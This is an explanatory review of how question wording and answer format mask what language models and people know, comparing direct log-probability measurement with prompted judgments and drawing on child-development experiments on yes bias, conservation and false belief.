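# How Question Wording and Answer Format Hide What Language Models and People Know

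## How a prediction becomes an answer

A language model takes in text and calculates, for every word it could add, how probable that word is as the next one. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model that has learned English agreement gives "are" a higher probability than "is", because the subject is "keys", not "cabinet". A researcher can also question the same model directly, by quoting the fragment and adding "What word is most likely to come next?". The model may now favour "is", or start on a sentence that contains no answer. Anyone who saw only that reply would wrongly conclude that the model had not learned agreement. The question adds a task demand, a term from developmental psychology for a requirement of a test that is not part of the construct (the underlying ability or knowledge that the test should measure).

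Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, use the fragment about the keys to show that a perfect answer would require each possible next word to have the same probability after the question as after the bare fragment. Nothing in how a model works guarantees this, and in their experiments the questions generally did no better than the bare text and often did worse.

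### Reading probabilities from a model

Models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They compute P(token | context), the probability of a token given everything before it. Multiplying these probabilities along a sentence gives the sentence's string probability, which soon becomes tiny. For example, ten words with a probability of one in ten each have a string probability of one in ten billion. Researchers therefore take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The result is a log probability, a negative number that is closer to zero for more probable text. Surprisal is the log probability with the sign reversed, so an unexpected word has a high surprisal. In base 2, a word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with a probability of one in a thousand has a surprisal of about 10 bits.

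The probability a model assigns to a single sentence is weak evidence of whether the sentence is grammatical, since length and rare words lower it too. Researchers therefore compare minimal pairs, which are two sentences that differ only in the feature being tested. "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" differ in one word, so a difference in probability mostly reflects the agreement error. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) defines a minimal pair formally as two sentences that start from the same intended message and are separated by exactly one error. "The moon emerges" and "A moons emerge" are not a minimal pair under this definition, because more than one error separates them.

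In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) calculate a model's preference between two sentences, S1 and S2, as log P(S1) − log P(S2). The sign shows which sentence the model favours, and the size shows by how much. With natural logarithms, a difference of 4 means that S1 has about 55 times the probability of S2.

Sometimes one sentence in a pair is better only because of the context. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, contrasts "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" with "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator", where capitals mark spoken stress. Both are good English sentences, but only the first fits after the question "Who did Phil give a book to?", so he compares their probabilities given that question.

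All of this requires access to the numbers. Song and colleagues noted in 2025 that most commercial models do not expose them, so they tested only models that anyone can download and run.

### Three steps between a prediction and a reply

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, identify three steps in turning a prediction into a correct reply: interpreting the question, accessing the prediction and producing the answer. One of their test items is a passage about a breakfast under a tree, where toast, fruit and clean cold water "almost made up for the lack of" the missing last word, "coffee". The simplest test is to give the model the passage and look up the probability of "coffee". The more demanding test adds a question before the passage about which word is most likely to come next, and the label "Prediction:" after it.

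To interpret this question, the model has to recognize that it is about the passage. It also has to take "next" to mean next after "lack of", even though the text it must continue ends with the label. A model can get either step wrong even if it would predict "coffee" when given the passage alone.

Accessing the prediction is a less obvious step because a standard left-to-right model already computes probabilities after every token, including after "lack of" when the passage sits inside a question. But the score depends on the probabilities after "Prediction:", which the model computes in a separate calculation over a longer text. The model therefore has to carry what it computed at the end of the passage over to the end of the prompt.

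Then the model has to give the answer in the required form. A model may be about to answer "coffee" and still give most of the probability for the next token to a quotation mark or to the start of a phrase such as "The most likely word". A scorer who looks only at the first token will count that as a failure. Song and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by adding the words "My answer is" after the question and measuring the probabilities from there.

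Hu and Frank present this division as a hypothetical way to break down the task. They did not observe three separate stages inside any model.

How hard each step is for a model depends partly on its training. A base model has been trained only to predict text, so a question is just more text to continue, and on many web pages the most natural continuation is another question. An instruction-tuned model has also been trained to follow instructions, so the pattern of question and short answer is familiar to it. Hu and Frank tested only base models and Pasternak tested only instruction-tuned ones, so the type of model alone could explain a difference between their results.

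Researchers can't look up the probability a person gives to "coffee" as they can with a language model. They have to infer a listener's expectation from something else, such as how quickly the listener reacts to the word, which Hu and Frank treat as the human counterpart of reading out a probability. Reaction time is a rougher measure, because tiredness and inattention also slow people down. Researchers can instead ask people what they expect, but then the same three steps come between the expectation and the answer. Linguists have long relied on speakers' judgments of sentences, but people's reports about their own mental states are sometimes unreliable, as Song and colleagues point out. Huang and Ferreira (2020), in *The Application of Signal Detection Theory to Acceptability Judgments*, give the example "The horse raced past the barn fell". The sentence is grammatical (it means that the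 horse that someone raced past the barn fell), but it is so hard to parse that many readers may mistake their own difficulty for a grammatical error.

### Forms of test

This literature often uses four terms for kinds of test. Direct measurement means reading the probabilities a model assigns to the test material, without asking it a question. A metalinguistic prompt is a question to the model about language. In a forced choice, the respondent picks from a fixed set of options, and in production, the respondent generates the answer freely. The terms overlap because the first two describe how the researcher poses the problem and the other two describe how the respondent answers. For example, a metalinguistic prompt can call for a forced choice, a free reply, or a yes or no.

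| Form of test | What the model receives | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Direct measurement | "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied", each alone | The grammatical sentence has the higher probability |
| Metalinguistic prompt, yes-no | One of the sentences, with a question whether it is good English | "Yes" is more probable than "No" for the grammatical sentence, and less probable for the other |
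| Metalinguistic prompt, forced choice | Both sentences, numbered, with a question which is better | The number of the grammatical sentence is the more probable reply |
| Production | A question or problem with no options | The model writes the right answer |

"Forced choice" covers two different procedures. In Pasternak's version, the model sees both options in the prompt and replies with a letter. In Hu and Frank's reasoning tests, the researchers give the model only the problem and compare the probabilities it assigns to the candidate answers as continuations. In one problem, a chair and a coat together cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but a quick subtraction gives $3. Suppose a model gives the right price a probability of 4% and the tempting price 2%, with the rest spread over other continuations. The model passes the forced choice, but when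 it has to write its own answer, it will most likely write something else.

Hu and Frank use cases like this to argue that production is the more demanding form. The probabilities are the same in both tests, but comparing options can reveal a real difference that is too small to show in what the model writes. They acknowledge that the argument is limited because somebody has to write the options, and badly chosen ones introduce errors. They also cite work in which models did better at production than at forced choice, and suggest this may be because the designers deliberately made the wrong options hard.

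### Demands and difficulty

Hu and Frank use arithmetic to explain the difference between reducing a test's task demands and simply making the test easier. Larger numbers or a wider range of operations make the arithmetic itself harder, so a respondent who can add 7 and 5 but not 4,738 and 2,965 has shown a limit in arithmetic ability. A word problem about a farmer who sells 7 eggs in the morning and 5 in the afternoon requires the same sum, but it adds the task demand of reading the story and working out that it calls for addition. Hu and Frank allow that familiar content may make the word problem easier for some respondents, in which case the score still reflects something besides arithmetic.

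Whether a requirement counts as a demand depends on what the test is for. If a school wants to know whether pupils can recognise a sum in an everyday situation, the egg story is part of what the test measures, and taking it out would spoil the test.

Hu and Frank acknowledge that their definition of task demands is informal and that psychology does not supply a precise one. For children, researchers can point to memory, attention and the ability to hold back a response, and to what they know about how these develop. It is unclear what the corresponding burdens are in a language model. Hu and Frank judged a demand to be low when the test resembled the model's training, as direct measurement does, or when it narrowed the range of possible answers, as forced choice does. They had reasonable grounds, but they made these judgments before the experiment. They could measure the demand gap, which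 is the difference in performance between a lower-demand and a higher-demand test of the same ability. Their main finding is that this gap tends to be wider in less capable models.

### Sensitivity and answer preference

A respondent can also score differently on two tests despite telling good items from bad ones equally well in both. Huang and Ferreira describe participants who are reluctant to call any sentence unacceptable, and others who reject whatever sounds slightly odd. The reluctant ones have a yes bias, a tendency to answer yes whatever the correct answer is. Signal detection theory separates such biases from sensitivity, the ability to tell good items from bad ones.

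The simplest version of the theory assumes that each sentence produces an impression of some strength. Impressions of correct sentences vary around a higher average than impressions of incorrect ones, and both follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with the same spread. The respondent answers yes whenever the impression passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in units of the spread. Two observable rates suffice to calculate it: the hit rate H, which is the share of correct items that get a yes, and the false alarm rate F, the share of incorrect items that get a yes. Then

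d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. The threshold has its own measure, c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], which is zero when there is no preference and negative when there is a yes bias.

Suppose a person or model judges 100 correct and 100 incorrect sentences, and answers yes to 90 of the correct ones and 60 of the incorrect ones. Then 90 + 40 = 130 of the 200 answers are right, or 65%. Since z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.60) is 0.25, d′ is about 1.03 and c is about −0.77, which indicates a strong yes bias.

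If the same respondent moved the threshold to the midpoint between the two averages, the bias would disappear and d′ would stay at 1.03. The proportion correct would then be Φ(d′/2), or about 70%, where Φ is the area under the standard normal curve up to a given point. In a two-option forced choice, the respondent sees one correct and one incorrect sentence together and picks the one that makes the stronger impression. The difference between two independent impressions has an average of d′ and a spread of √2, because variances add, so the proportion correct is Φ(d′/√2), or about 77%.

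| Test, with d′ = 1.03 throughout | Calculation | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-no, with the yes bias | (0.90 + 0.40) / 2 | 65% |
| Yes-no, without bias | Φ(0.51) | 70% |
| Forced choice between two | Φ(0.73) | 77% |

The top and bottom rows differ by twelve percentage points, but the respondent can tell the sentences apart equally well in both.

The calculation assumes that d′ is the same in both formats. Lesmes, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds*, built their tests of human perception on that assumption. When the same observers detected faint signals in both formats, the estimated thresholds differed on average by less than half a decibel, or about 12% in signal strength. For sentences and language models, it is a working assumption, and there are reasons to doubt it. Pasternak suggests that seeing two sentences side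 by side makes it clearer what the question is about, which would lower the task demand in addition to the statistical advantage. Forced choice is also subject to answer preferences, since a model may favour whichever option comes first. Pasternak presents every pair in both orders to cancel this out, as do Song and colleagues.

Scoring rules matter as much as formats. Hu and Levy count a yes-no answer as right when "Yes" is more probable than "No" for a good sentence, or less probable for a bad one, so a model that always favours "Yes" gets the bad sentences wrong. Pasternak asks the same kind of question but requires only that the log probability of "Yes" minus that of "No" be higher for the good sentence than for the bad one. A constant bias towards "Yes" adds the same amount to both differences and cancels out. Two papers can report different "yes-no accuracy" for the same model because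 only one of the scores is affected by the bias.

Equal scores can mislead in the same way. A score of 70% corresponds to a d′ of about 1.05 in an unbiased yes-no test but only about 0.74 in a two-option forced choice. Raw percentages from different formats are therefore not directly comparable, and a difference between them is not evidence of a demand gap until the analysis accounts for the format and the respondent's preference for some answers over others.

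## What experiments with children and adults show

Psychologists had to deal with task demands long before anyone tested a language model, because young children often understand things they cannot yet say. Infants of 6 to 9 months look towards an object when someone names it, although most cannot talk. Hu and Frank cite this result as a case where a test of speaking would miss what the infants understand. Once children can talk, researchers mostly ask them questions, and the form of the question affects the answers.

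### Children who say yes

Yes-no questions are the most common kind. In *Young Children's Response Tendencies Toward Yes–No Questions Concerning Actions*, Fritzley, Lindsay and Lee (2013) reviewed the studies of preschoolers that the journal *Child Development* published between 2000 and 2003. Of these studies, 69% used questions, and 55% of those questions were yes-no.

*Do young children always say yes to yes-no questions?* (Fritzley and Lee, 2003) reports four experiments on how 2- to 5-year-olds answer yes-no questions, including questions that nobody could understand. The 2-year-olds had a consistent bias toward saying yes. The 4- and 5-year-olds were unbiased when the question made sense but tended to say no when it did not. The results for 3-year-olds were mixed.

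Fritzley's master's thesis (2000), which has the same title, describes an experiment of this kind in detail. Twenty children of each age saw four familiar objects, such as a ball and a key, and four unfamiliar ones, such as a tyre pressure gauge. Fritzley first told them the names and uses of any objects they did not know. She then asked four questions about each object. For the ball, these were "Is this round?", "Is this black?" and two with invented words, including "Is this for making socokie?". She told the children they could say "I don't know". The table gives the results for the unfamiliar objects. The sensitivity (d′) and bias (c) in the last two columns are calculated from the pooled answers, so they are approximate.

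| Age | "Yes" when yes was right | "Yes" when no was right | "Yes" to nonsense | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94% | 71% | 87% | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| 3 | 89% | 38% | 46% | 1.5 | −0.4 |
| 4 | 96% | 18% | 31% | 2.7 | −0.4 |
| 5 | 91% | 10% | 9% | 2.6 | 0.0 |

The 2-year-olds could tell true descriptions of these objects from false ones to some extent, since their d′ was well above zero, but they were worse at it than the older children and also had a strong bias toward answering yes. The improvement with age is therefore partly a gain in sensitivity and partly the loss of this bias. Because of the bias, a researcher who asked only questions whose right answer was yes would wrongly conclude that 2-year-olds knew as much about the objects as 5-year-olds, and one who asked only questions whose right answer was no would wrongly conclude that they knew almost nothing.

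The nonsense questions are useful because a child can't know the answer, so the reply shows what the child does when in doubt. Two-year-olds mostly said yes. Five-year-olds said no two thirds of the time and "I don't know" about a quarter of the time. So when a 5-year-old wrongly says no, it may be because the child did not understand the question.

In the 2013 study, Fritzley and colleagues asked about events instead of objects. They tested 30 children of each age from 2 to 5, and 30 college students. For example, the experimenter rolled a ball and asked "Did I roll the ball?", "Did I bounce the ball?" and "Did I twireno the ball?". The 2-year-olds again leaned towards yes on every kind of question. The experimenter then asked the children to repeat the actions, and they reproduced 95% of them, so forgetting does not explain the 2-year-olds' wrong answers. Some of the 2-year-olds may still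 have been unsure what "bounce" means, which repeating the action does not test.

The adults answered all the sensible questions correctly. Telling people that "I don't know" was an acceptable answer evidently did little to stop them from guessing at the nonsense questions. The experimenter reminded everyone three times, yet the adults gave that answer to only 78 of the 180 nonsense questions (43%) and mostly said no to the rest. The children gave it in 1.6% of all their answers, and none of the 2-year-olds ever did.

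A second experiment, with 80 other children, repeated the questions after a week. By then the children could reproduce an average of 2.1 of every 3 actions, down from 2.7. The 4- and 5-year-olds had developed a bias towards no even on sensible questions about odd actions, such as kicking a toothbrush. The 2-year-olds' yes bias had disappeared in two of the four conditions. Because a child's bias can change, researchers cannot measure it once and subtract it from every later score.

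This may help explain why other studies disagree. Mehrani and Peterson (2017), in *Interviewing preschoolers*, list findings of both a yes bias and a no bias. In one of the no-bias findings, children interviewed about a traumatic injury were especially likely to say no if they were uncertain. Behzadnia and Mehrani Rad, in *Young children's activity involvement and responses to yes/no questions*, asked 107 Persian preschoolers positive and negative questions about a colouring activity, and found that the children tended to comply with the question instead of generally preferring "yes" or "no". Fritzley and colleagues point out that earlier studies mixed questions about objects with questions about actions. Some also combined children aged 3 to 5 into one group, which would average out opposite biases.

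Offering a choice between two answers removes the yes bias, but it can introduce another one. When Peterson and Grant (2001) gave preschoolers both kinds of question, the children leaned towards yes on the yes-no questions but chose the first and second options of the two-option questions equally often. Younger children may favour the last option. UCI News' *If asked the right way, toddlers will choose broccoli over cake* (2019) describes research in which toddlers tended to do so up to the age of about 3. The researchers then asked 24 preschoolers to name toy characters by choosing between two invented names. Most of them also preferred the last option, and for most the preference was stronger for long names such as "Hootamawhirl" and "Haykidosi" than for short ones such as "Stog" and "Meeb", probably because the last name is easier to hold in memory. Swapping the order of the options shows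 whether a child has a preference or is just repeating what came last.

Some questions also depend on pragmatic inference, which means working out what a speaker wants beyond the literal words. Evans, Stolzenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Young Children's Difficulty with Indirect Speech Acts*, discuss questions such as "Do you know where it happened?" A child who knows the place can truthfully answer only "yes". An interviewer who wanted to know the place may then underestimate what the child remembers.

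### Asking about the same quantity twice

Conservation is the understanding that a quantity stays the same when only its appearance changes. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget tested it by showing a child two equal quantities, changing how one looked, and asking whether they were still equal. *Cognitive Development* (Gelman, 1978) describes the version with two rows of ten checkers. After the experimenter spreads out one row, children of 5 or younger typically say the numbers are no longer equal, while children of 7 or 8 say they are still equal, as adults do.

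In the standard procedure, the experimenter asks the same question before and after the change. Baucal, Arcidiacono and Budjevac (2012), in *Is there an equal (amount of) juice?*, explain why this could mislead a child who understands conservation. When a parent asks "Did you wash your hands?", hears "yes" and asks again, the child learns that the first answer was wrong. A child in the experiment may draw the same conclusion and switch from "equal" to "not equal".

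Rose and Blank tested this idea in 1974 by leaving out the first question. According to ShortCutsTV (2011), a producer of psychology teaching material, 6-year-olds were more likely to answer correctly when they heard only one question. McGarrigle and Donaldson, also in 1974, changed who rearranged the row. An adult who carefully spreads out a row and then asks about the number seems to be hinting that the number has changed. In their version, a "naughty teddy" messed up the row, and more children said the number was still the same.

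Both results suggest that the standard test underestimates children, but neither shows by how much. Baucal and colleagues list eight studies of the repeated question between 1974 and 2006 and report that the one-question version was easier in some and no easier in others. In the teddy experiment, a child who is busy watching the teddy might not notice that the row has become longer, and would then say "the same" without understanding anything about number. Ruling this out would require trials in which the teddy removes a counter. Children who understand conservation should then say that the number has changed, while distracted children would still say it is the same.

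Baucal and colleagues tested 104 first-graders in Belgrade, who were 7 years and 8 months old on average, to isolate the effect of repeating the question. In the standard task, the experimenter poured juice from one of two identical glasses into a taller, thinner one. In the modified task, the experimenter poured it into another glass of the same shape. Nothing looked different afterwards, so a child who changed the answer was probably not reacting to appearances. Still, 58 children (56%) changed it. Some may have thought that a little juice had stayed behind in the first glass, but this seems unlikely to explain why more than half of the children changed their answer.

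The effect of asking twice was therefore large, but it can't explain all of the failures on the standard task. Of the 75 children who failed that task, 28 had kept their answer in the modified one. These children could hear a question twice without changing their answer, but the taller glass still misled them. Another 11 children changed their answer in the modified task but passed the standard one. If sensitivity to repetition were enough to cause failure, they should have failed the standard task too.

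The order of the tasks also mattered. When the modified task came first, 34 of 50 children changed their answer in it, compared with 24 of 54 when it came second. Performance on the two tasks was related only when the modified task came first. In that order, 85% of the children who changed their answer went on to fail the standard task, compared with 56% of those who did not. Baucal and colleagues suggest that being misled once made children more alert to what the adult seemed to want. If they are right, earlier items in a test can add a task demand to later ones.

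### Predicting what a mistaken person will do

The dispute over false beliefs is harder to resolve, because researchers disagree about what the easier tests measure. Baillargeon, Scott and He (2010) describe the classic task, in which Sally hides a marble in a basket and leaves, and Ann moves it to a box. The experimenter asks where Sally will look for the marble when she returns. Children typically point to the basket from about age 4, while most 3-year-olds point to the box.

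The 3-year-olds consistently choose the place where the marble really is. They are not guessing, since guesses would be right half the time. They may not understand that Sally can be wrong, or they may understand but be unable to hold back the answer that their own knowledge suggests.

Setoh, Scott and Baillargeon tried to separate these explanations in 2016 by reducing two demands at once. In their story, someone takes the object away, so the child does not have to resist pointing to its real location. Before the question about the false belief, the children also practised answering two easy "where" questions by pointing to one of two pictures. The Illinois News Bureau reports that toddlers of 30 and 33 months succeeded on this modified task, more than a year before children usually pass the standard one. Toddlers failed if the practice was less helpful or if the object stayed in its second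 hiding place. This suggests that the demands add up, and that removing only one may not be enough.

How far the score rises also matters. Earlier attempts to reduce the pull of the real location often raised young children's performance only from below chance to chance. That is weak evidence of understanding, because a child who knows nothing about beliefs would also score 50% by guessing once the real location no longer misleads them. The claim about toddlers depends on scores above 50%.

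Other researchers leave out the question and watch where children look. Scott and colleagues (2012) describe experiments by Garnham and others in which 2- to 4-year-olds heard a story, acted out with props, about a character who hides an object. The experimenters recorded where the children looked as they waited for the character to return. Some children looked at the correct place but then answered the direct question incorrectly. With infants, researchers often measure surprise instead. An infant who expects Sally to go to the basket should look longer if she goes to the box.

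Critics point out that several laboratories have failed to reproduce some of the looking results. A failed replication with infants can have many causes, including tired participants and small changes in the videos, but an effect that disappears so easily is a poor basis for claims about what infants understand. Critics also question what the results that hold up show. When the object has left the scene, a toddler could answer correctly without any idea of what Sally believes, by pointing to the last place where she and the object were together. Toddlers using this shortcut would answer wrongly if Sally had watched the object leave, because she would then have no reason to look there.

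A child could also pass the standard task with a shortcut, by assuming that someone who was absent will get things wrong and picking the basket because it is the wrong place. Such a child would make mistakes when an absent person happens to be right. Passing this harder task is therefore not conclusive evidence of understanding either, and a researcher who rejects the toddler results because a shortcut could explain them has to apply the same standard to 4-year-olds.

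### Agreement in surveys of adults

Adults have a yes bias too, at least in surveys. Researchers call it acquiescence, a tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. In her review of this literature, Fritzley lists task difficulty and the respondent's knowledge of the subject and cognitive skills among the factors that affect it. The bias is often absent when the questions are easy and tends to appear when people know little about the subject. One proposed explanation is politeness.

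Researchers can detect acquiescence by giving half of the respondents a statement and the other half its opposite. Suppose that 65% of one group agree that "The city should build more roads" and 50% of the other group agree that "The city should not build more roads". The two percentages add up to 115%, although no one can consistently hold both views. If a share *a* of people agree with anything, and a share *p* of the rest really want more roads, then

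a + (1 − a)p = 0.65 and a + (1 − a)(1 − p) = 0.50.

Adding the equations gives 1 + a = 1.15, so *a* is 15% and *p* is about 59%. Using only the first statement would have overstated support by six percentage points, and using only the second would have understated it by nine. The calculation assumes that everyone else has an opinion and reports it correctly, which is not always true.

Adults in the study by Fritzley and colleagues tended to say no to nonsense questions, so the survey results do not show that adults say yes whenever they are unsure. An opinion statement about roads sounds reasonable, and agreeing with it has no consequences. A question about whether someone "twirenoed" a ball gives no such reason to agree. In both cases, people who lacked an answer still gave one, and the wording influenced their choice.

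### The word people write and the words they expect

The closest human counterpart to the gap between a model's predictions and its replies comes from research on reading. In a cloze task, participants see an unfinished sentence such as "I purchased a" and write a continuation, usually one word. Researchers estimate how predictable a word is from the share of participants who write it. Oh and Linzen (2026), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, explain that this method works poorly for unlikely words. Hardly anyone will write "cassowary", and finding out which of two words this unlikely is more predictable could take many millions of participants.

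Oh and Linzen show an example with cloze responses from 41 people, in which the smallest possible share above zero is 1 in 41, or 2.4%. If a word has a one in a thousand chance of being someone's answer, there is a 96% chance that none of the 41 will write it. If another word's chance is one in a hundred thousand, almost certainly nobody will write it. Both words will usually score zero, although one is a hundred times as probable as the other.

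Reading times can show such differences because every reader has to read the word, whether or not they would have written it. Researchers record how long the eyes rest on each word, or how long people take to press a key to reveal the next one. Reading time depends roughly on the logarithm of a word's probability, so each tenfold drop in probability adds a similar delay. The two words in the example differ by about 6.6 bits of surprisal, so with enough readers, a difference in reading time should be detectable.

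Readers also seem to expect kinds of words as well as particular words. Oh and Linzen use the sentence "Elvis Presley was born in the city of". A reader who does not know that the answer is Tupelo will still expect the name of a city. Studies of reading have found that people process an unlikely word more easily when it is close in meaning to a predictable one. In a cloze task, a reader who did not know Presley's birthplace would have to name one city or leave the space blank, and the answer would show little of this broader expectation.

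The comparison with models is imperfect, partly because a model's probabilities all come from one system, whereas cloze percentages come from many people who each give one answer. If 30% of participants write "banana", every participant may consider it fairly likely, or 30% may be sure of it while the others never think of it. Cloze scores and reading times also have different units, so researchers can't subtract one from the other as they can with two accuracy scores. The evidence shows that reading times contain information that cloze answers miss, but it doesn't measure the size of a human demand gap.

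Reading times also reflect more than prediction. "The old man the boat" means that old people operate the boat, but most readers take "man" for a noun and have to start again. Language models predict only a mild slowdown on this sentence, while people often have severe difficulty. Part of the delay may come from rebuilding the sentence rather than from surprise at a word.

Reading measures are also hard to check against the probabilities of rare words. Cloze tasks can't provide these probabilities, so researchers usually take them from language models and compare them with reading times. Until about 2022, models that were better at predicting the next word also matched human reading times better. Oh and Linzen report that the relationship then reversed, because newer models predict many words that people don't. They attribute this to the models' memory for their training data and for earlier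 parts of the text. An English-speaking child has heard or read at most about 100 million words by the age of 12, while the training data of Llama 3, a model released by Meta in 2024, contained as many as 15 trillion. A mismatch between such a model's estimates and reading times may therefore reflect the model's unusual knowledge rather than a fault in the reading measure.

### How to check an indirect measure

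If an experimenter changes only one requirement of a test and the score changes, that requirement must have affected the score. Baucal and colleagues used this reasoning to tell that something other than the look of the juice made children change their minds. But the higher of two scores is not necessarily the more accurate one. Gaze, pointing and reading delays all have causes besides the ability that researchers want to measure, and a good reason to trust one of these measures is little reason to trust the others.

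Several decades of research had linked preschoolers' answers on standard false-belief tasks to their social environment. Roby (2018) found a similar link in toddlers, using an easier task that tracks where they look. Toddlers whose parents talked more about thoughts and other mental states were better at looking ahead to the right place. This shared link supports the view that the two kinds of task have something in common, although these toddlers may simply follow stories better.

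Oh and Linzen propose a more direct test for reading times. Researchers would time people as they read sentences about real people and places, then ask them which of the facts they already knew. If reading times measure what a person expects, readers who knew where Elvis was born should slow down less at "Tupelo" than those who did not.

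## Experiments that compare word probabilities with prompted answers

For many language models, researchers can read out the word probabilities for a sentence and also ask the model about that sentence. Hu and Levy compared the two methods in 2023 because linguists had started to draw conclusions from prompted answers alone. Roni Katzir, for example, had asked ChatGPT which of two English sentences was better formed, and then argued that language models are poor theories of human language.

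### Four experiments on six models

All six models belong to an earlier generation. Three were versions of Flan-T5, which learned to fill in missing text and then to follow instructions. They had 80 million, 780 million and 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The other three were OpenAI models. Text-curie-001 is a GPT-3 model trained only to predict text, while text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 are GPT-3.5 models with further training.

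Each experiment used direct measurement and three metalinguistic prompts: a simple question, an instruction and a complex question. In the word tasks, the simple question put the sentence last, so the answer came immediately after it. The instruction added "You are a helpful writing assistant" and gave the task as an order. The complex question put the sentence first, so the question came between the sentence and the answer. The table shows how the simple question would present the sentence about the keys in each experiment.

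| Experiment | Direct measurement | Simple question | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a word | "The keys to the cabinet" | "What word is most likely to come next in the following sentence?", then the fragment | The log probability of "are" |
| Comparing two words | The same fragment | The same question with "(are, or is)" added | "Are" is more probable than "is" |
| Judging one sentence | "The keys to the cabinet are here" and "The keys to the cabinet is here", each alone | "Is the following sentence a good sentence of English?", then one of them | Direct: the first sentence is more probable. Prompt: "Yes" beats "No" for the first and loses for the second |
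| Comparing two sentences | The same two sentences, each alone | "Which sentence is a better English sentence?", then both, numbered | The first sentence, or its number, is more probable |

The word prediction experiment used 384 simple factual sentences, such as one about a butterfly's four large wings, and 222 openings of American news articles from March 2023, which the models were unlikely to have seen in training. The word comparison experiment tested plausibility with 395 pairs, such as an archer who released "the arrow" or "the interview". The two sentence experiments tested grammar with the same 735 pairs, drawn from the collections SyntaxGym and BLiMP (the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs).

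Direct measurement gave the best result in nearly every case. One exception was the smallest Flan-T5 model, which predicted final words best after the instruction. The complex question worked relatively well for the largest Flan-T5 model on that same task and for the two GPT-3.5 models in the plausibility test. On grammar, showing the models both sentences raised prompted accuracy for every model that scored above chance.

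Hu and Levy also correlated the size of each model's preferences under the two methods. The correlation weakened as the task became less like predicting a word and as the prompt put more text between the sentence and the answer. The high agreement on the tasks most like word prediction is weak evidence that models can report their predictions, because when a question ends with "The keys to the cabinet", a model can ignore the question and continue the fragment.

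In a preliminary test in Mandarin Chinese, prompting clearly did better than direct measurement in one case, reversing the usual pattern. When comparing pairs of sentences, text-davinci-003 was right about 80% of the time when prompted and about 60% when its probabilities were measured directly. Hu and Levy suggest that a model built mainly for English may need more Chinese text before it can score a Chinese sentence well, and that the prompts provided that text.

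They acknowledge several limits. Their prompts contained no worked examples, which might have improved the answers. They tried only three kinds of prompt. Song and colleagues later added others, such as asking a model which sentence it was more likely to produce. They also left out ChatGPT and GPT-4 because OpenAI did not provide token probabilities for its chat models.

### Plausible and implausible events

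Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024) asked whether instruction tuning changes the result in *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*. They tested base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral, Falcon and MPT, all with 7 billion parameters. Some sentence pairs contrasted a possible event with an impossible one, such as a teacher buying a laptop and a laptop buying a teacher. Harder pairs contrasted a likely event with an unlikely one, as in "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny". Both sentences contain the same words, so neither length nor word frequency can explain a preference.

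Direct measurement worked for all six models. It was right for 71–82% of the harder pairs and 91–97% of the others, while people's average ratings were right for 95% and at least 99%. Falcon and MPT answered at chance whatever the prompt. Mistral's results on the harder pairs varied widely:

| Test | Chance | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct measurement | 50% | 82% | 73% |
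| Choice between the two sentences | 50% | 63% | 84% |
| Longer prompt that first defines plausibility | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Rating from 1 to 7 | 50% | 46% | 61% |
| Yes or no for each sentence | 25% | 14% | 46% |

In the last row, a pair counts as correct only if the model is right about both sentences. A model that always favours "Yes" would score 0%, even if it favoured "Yes" more strongly for the plausible sentence than for the implausible one in every pair. The 14% may therefore reflect a preference for one answer more than a lack of knowledge.

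Kauf and colleagues conclude that log probabilities are the more reliable measure, since the prompt that worked for Mistral failed for the other models. This is a good reason to start with probabilities when testing an unfamiliar model. But for the instruction-tuned Mistral, log probabilities underestimated the model by 11 percentage points. Much of the drop in the log-probability score after instruction tuning came from sentences in the active voice. The active and passive versions of a sentence describe the same event, so the probabilities must also have reflected something other than plausibility.

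The result also depends on whether researchers measure the probability of a single word or the whole sentence. In a second experiment, the sentence "The girl had a little beak and a bright yellow tail" followed either a sentence about a girl who dressed up as a canary or an unhelpful one about a cute child. The key word, here "beak", was more probable after the helpful sentence in 90–99% of items, depending on the model, but the whole target sentence was more probable in only 76–84%. Kauf and colleagues explain that the models quickly adjust after an unexpected "beak", and the words that follow may become as probable as they are after the costume sentence, or more so. The probability of the whole sentence therefore partly hides how unexpected "beak" was.

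### Matching the format and the scoring

In Hu and Levy's yes-no experiment, direct measurement compares the probabilities of two sentences, while the prompt asks for a verdict on a single sentence. A bias toward answering yes can therefore lower only the prompted score. The experiment in which the prompt showed both sentences is a fairer comparison. Direct measurement usually scored higher there too, so the difference in format can't explain the whole result.

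*How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments* (Ide, Nishida and colleagues, 2024) kept the yes-no question but changed the scoring. It counted a pair as correct if "Yes" had a higher share of the probability for the good sentence than for the bad one. It also asked models to choose between sentences labelled A and B. The table gives the models' accuracy on BLiMP, where a majority vote of 20 people reaches 88.6%.

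| Model | Direct measurement | "Yes" compared across the pair | Choice of A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, base | 79.6% | 73.6% | 77.4% |
| Llama 3, instruction-tuned | 77.1% | 88.9% | 81.9% |
| Mixtral, base | 82.5% | 84.1% | 76.5% |
| Mixtral, instruction-tuned | 82.3% | 84.0% | 80.5% |
| Qwen2, base | 80.4% | 89.0% | 80.8% |
| Qwen2, instruction-tuned | 79.7% | 86.8% | 82.5% |

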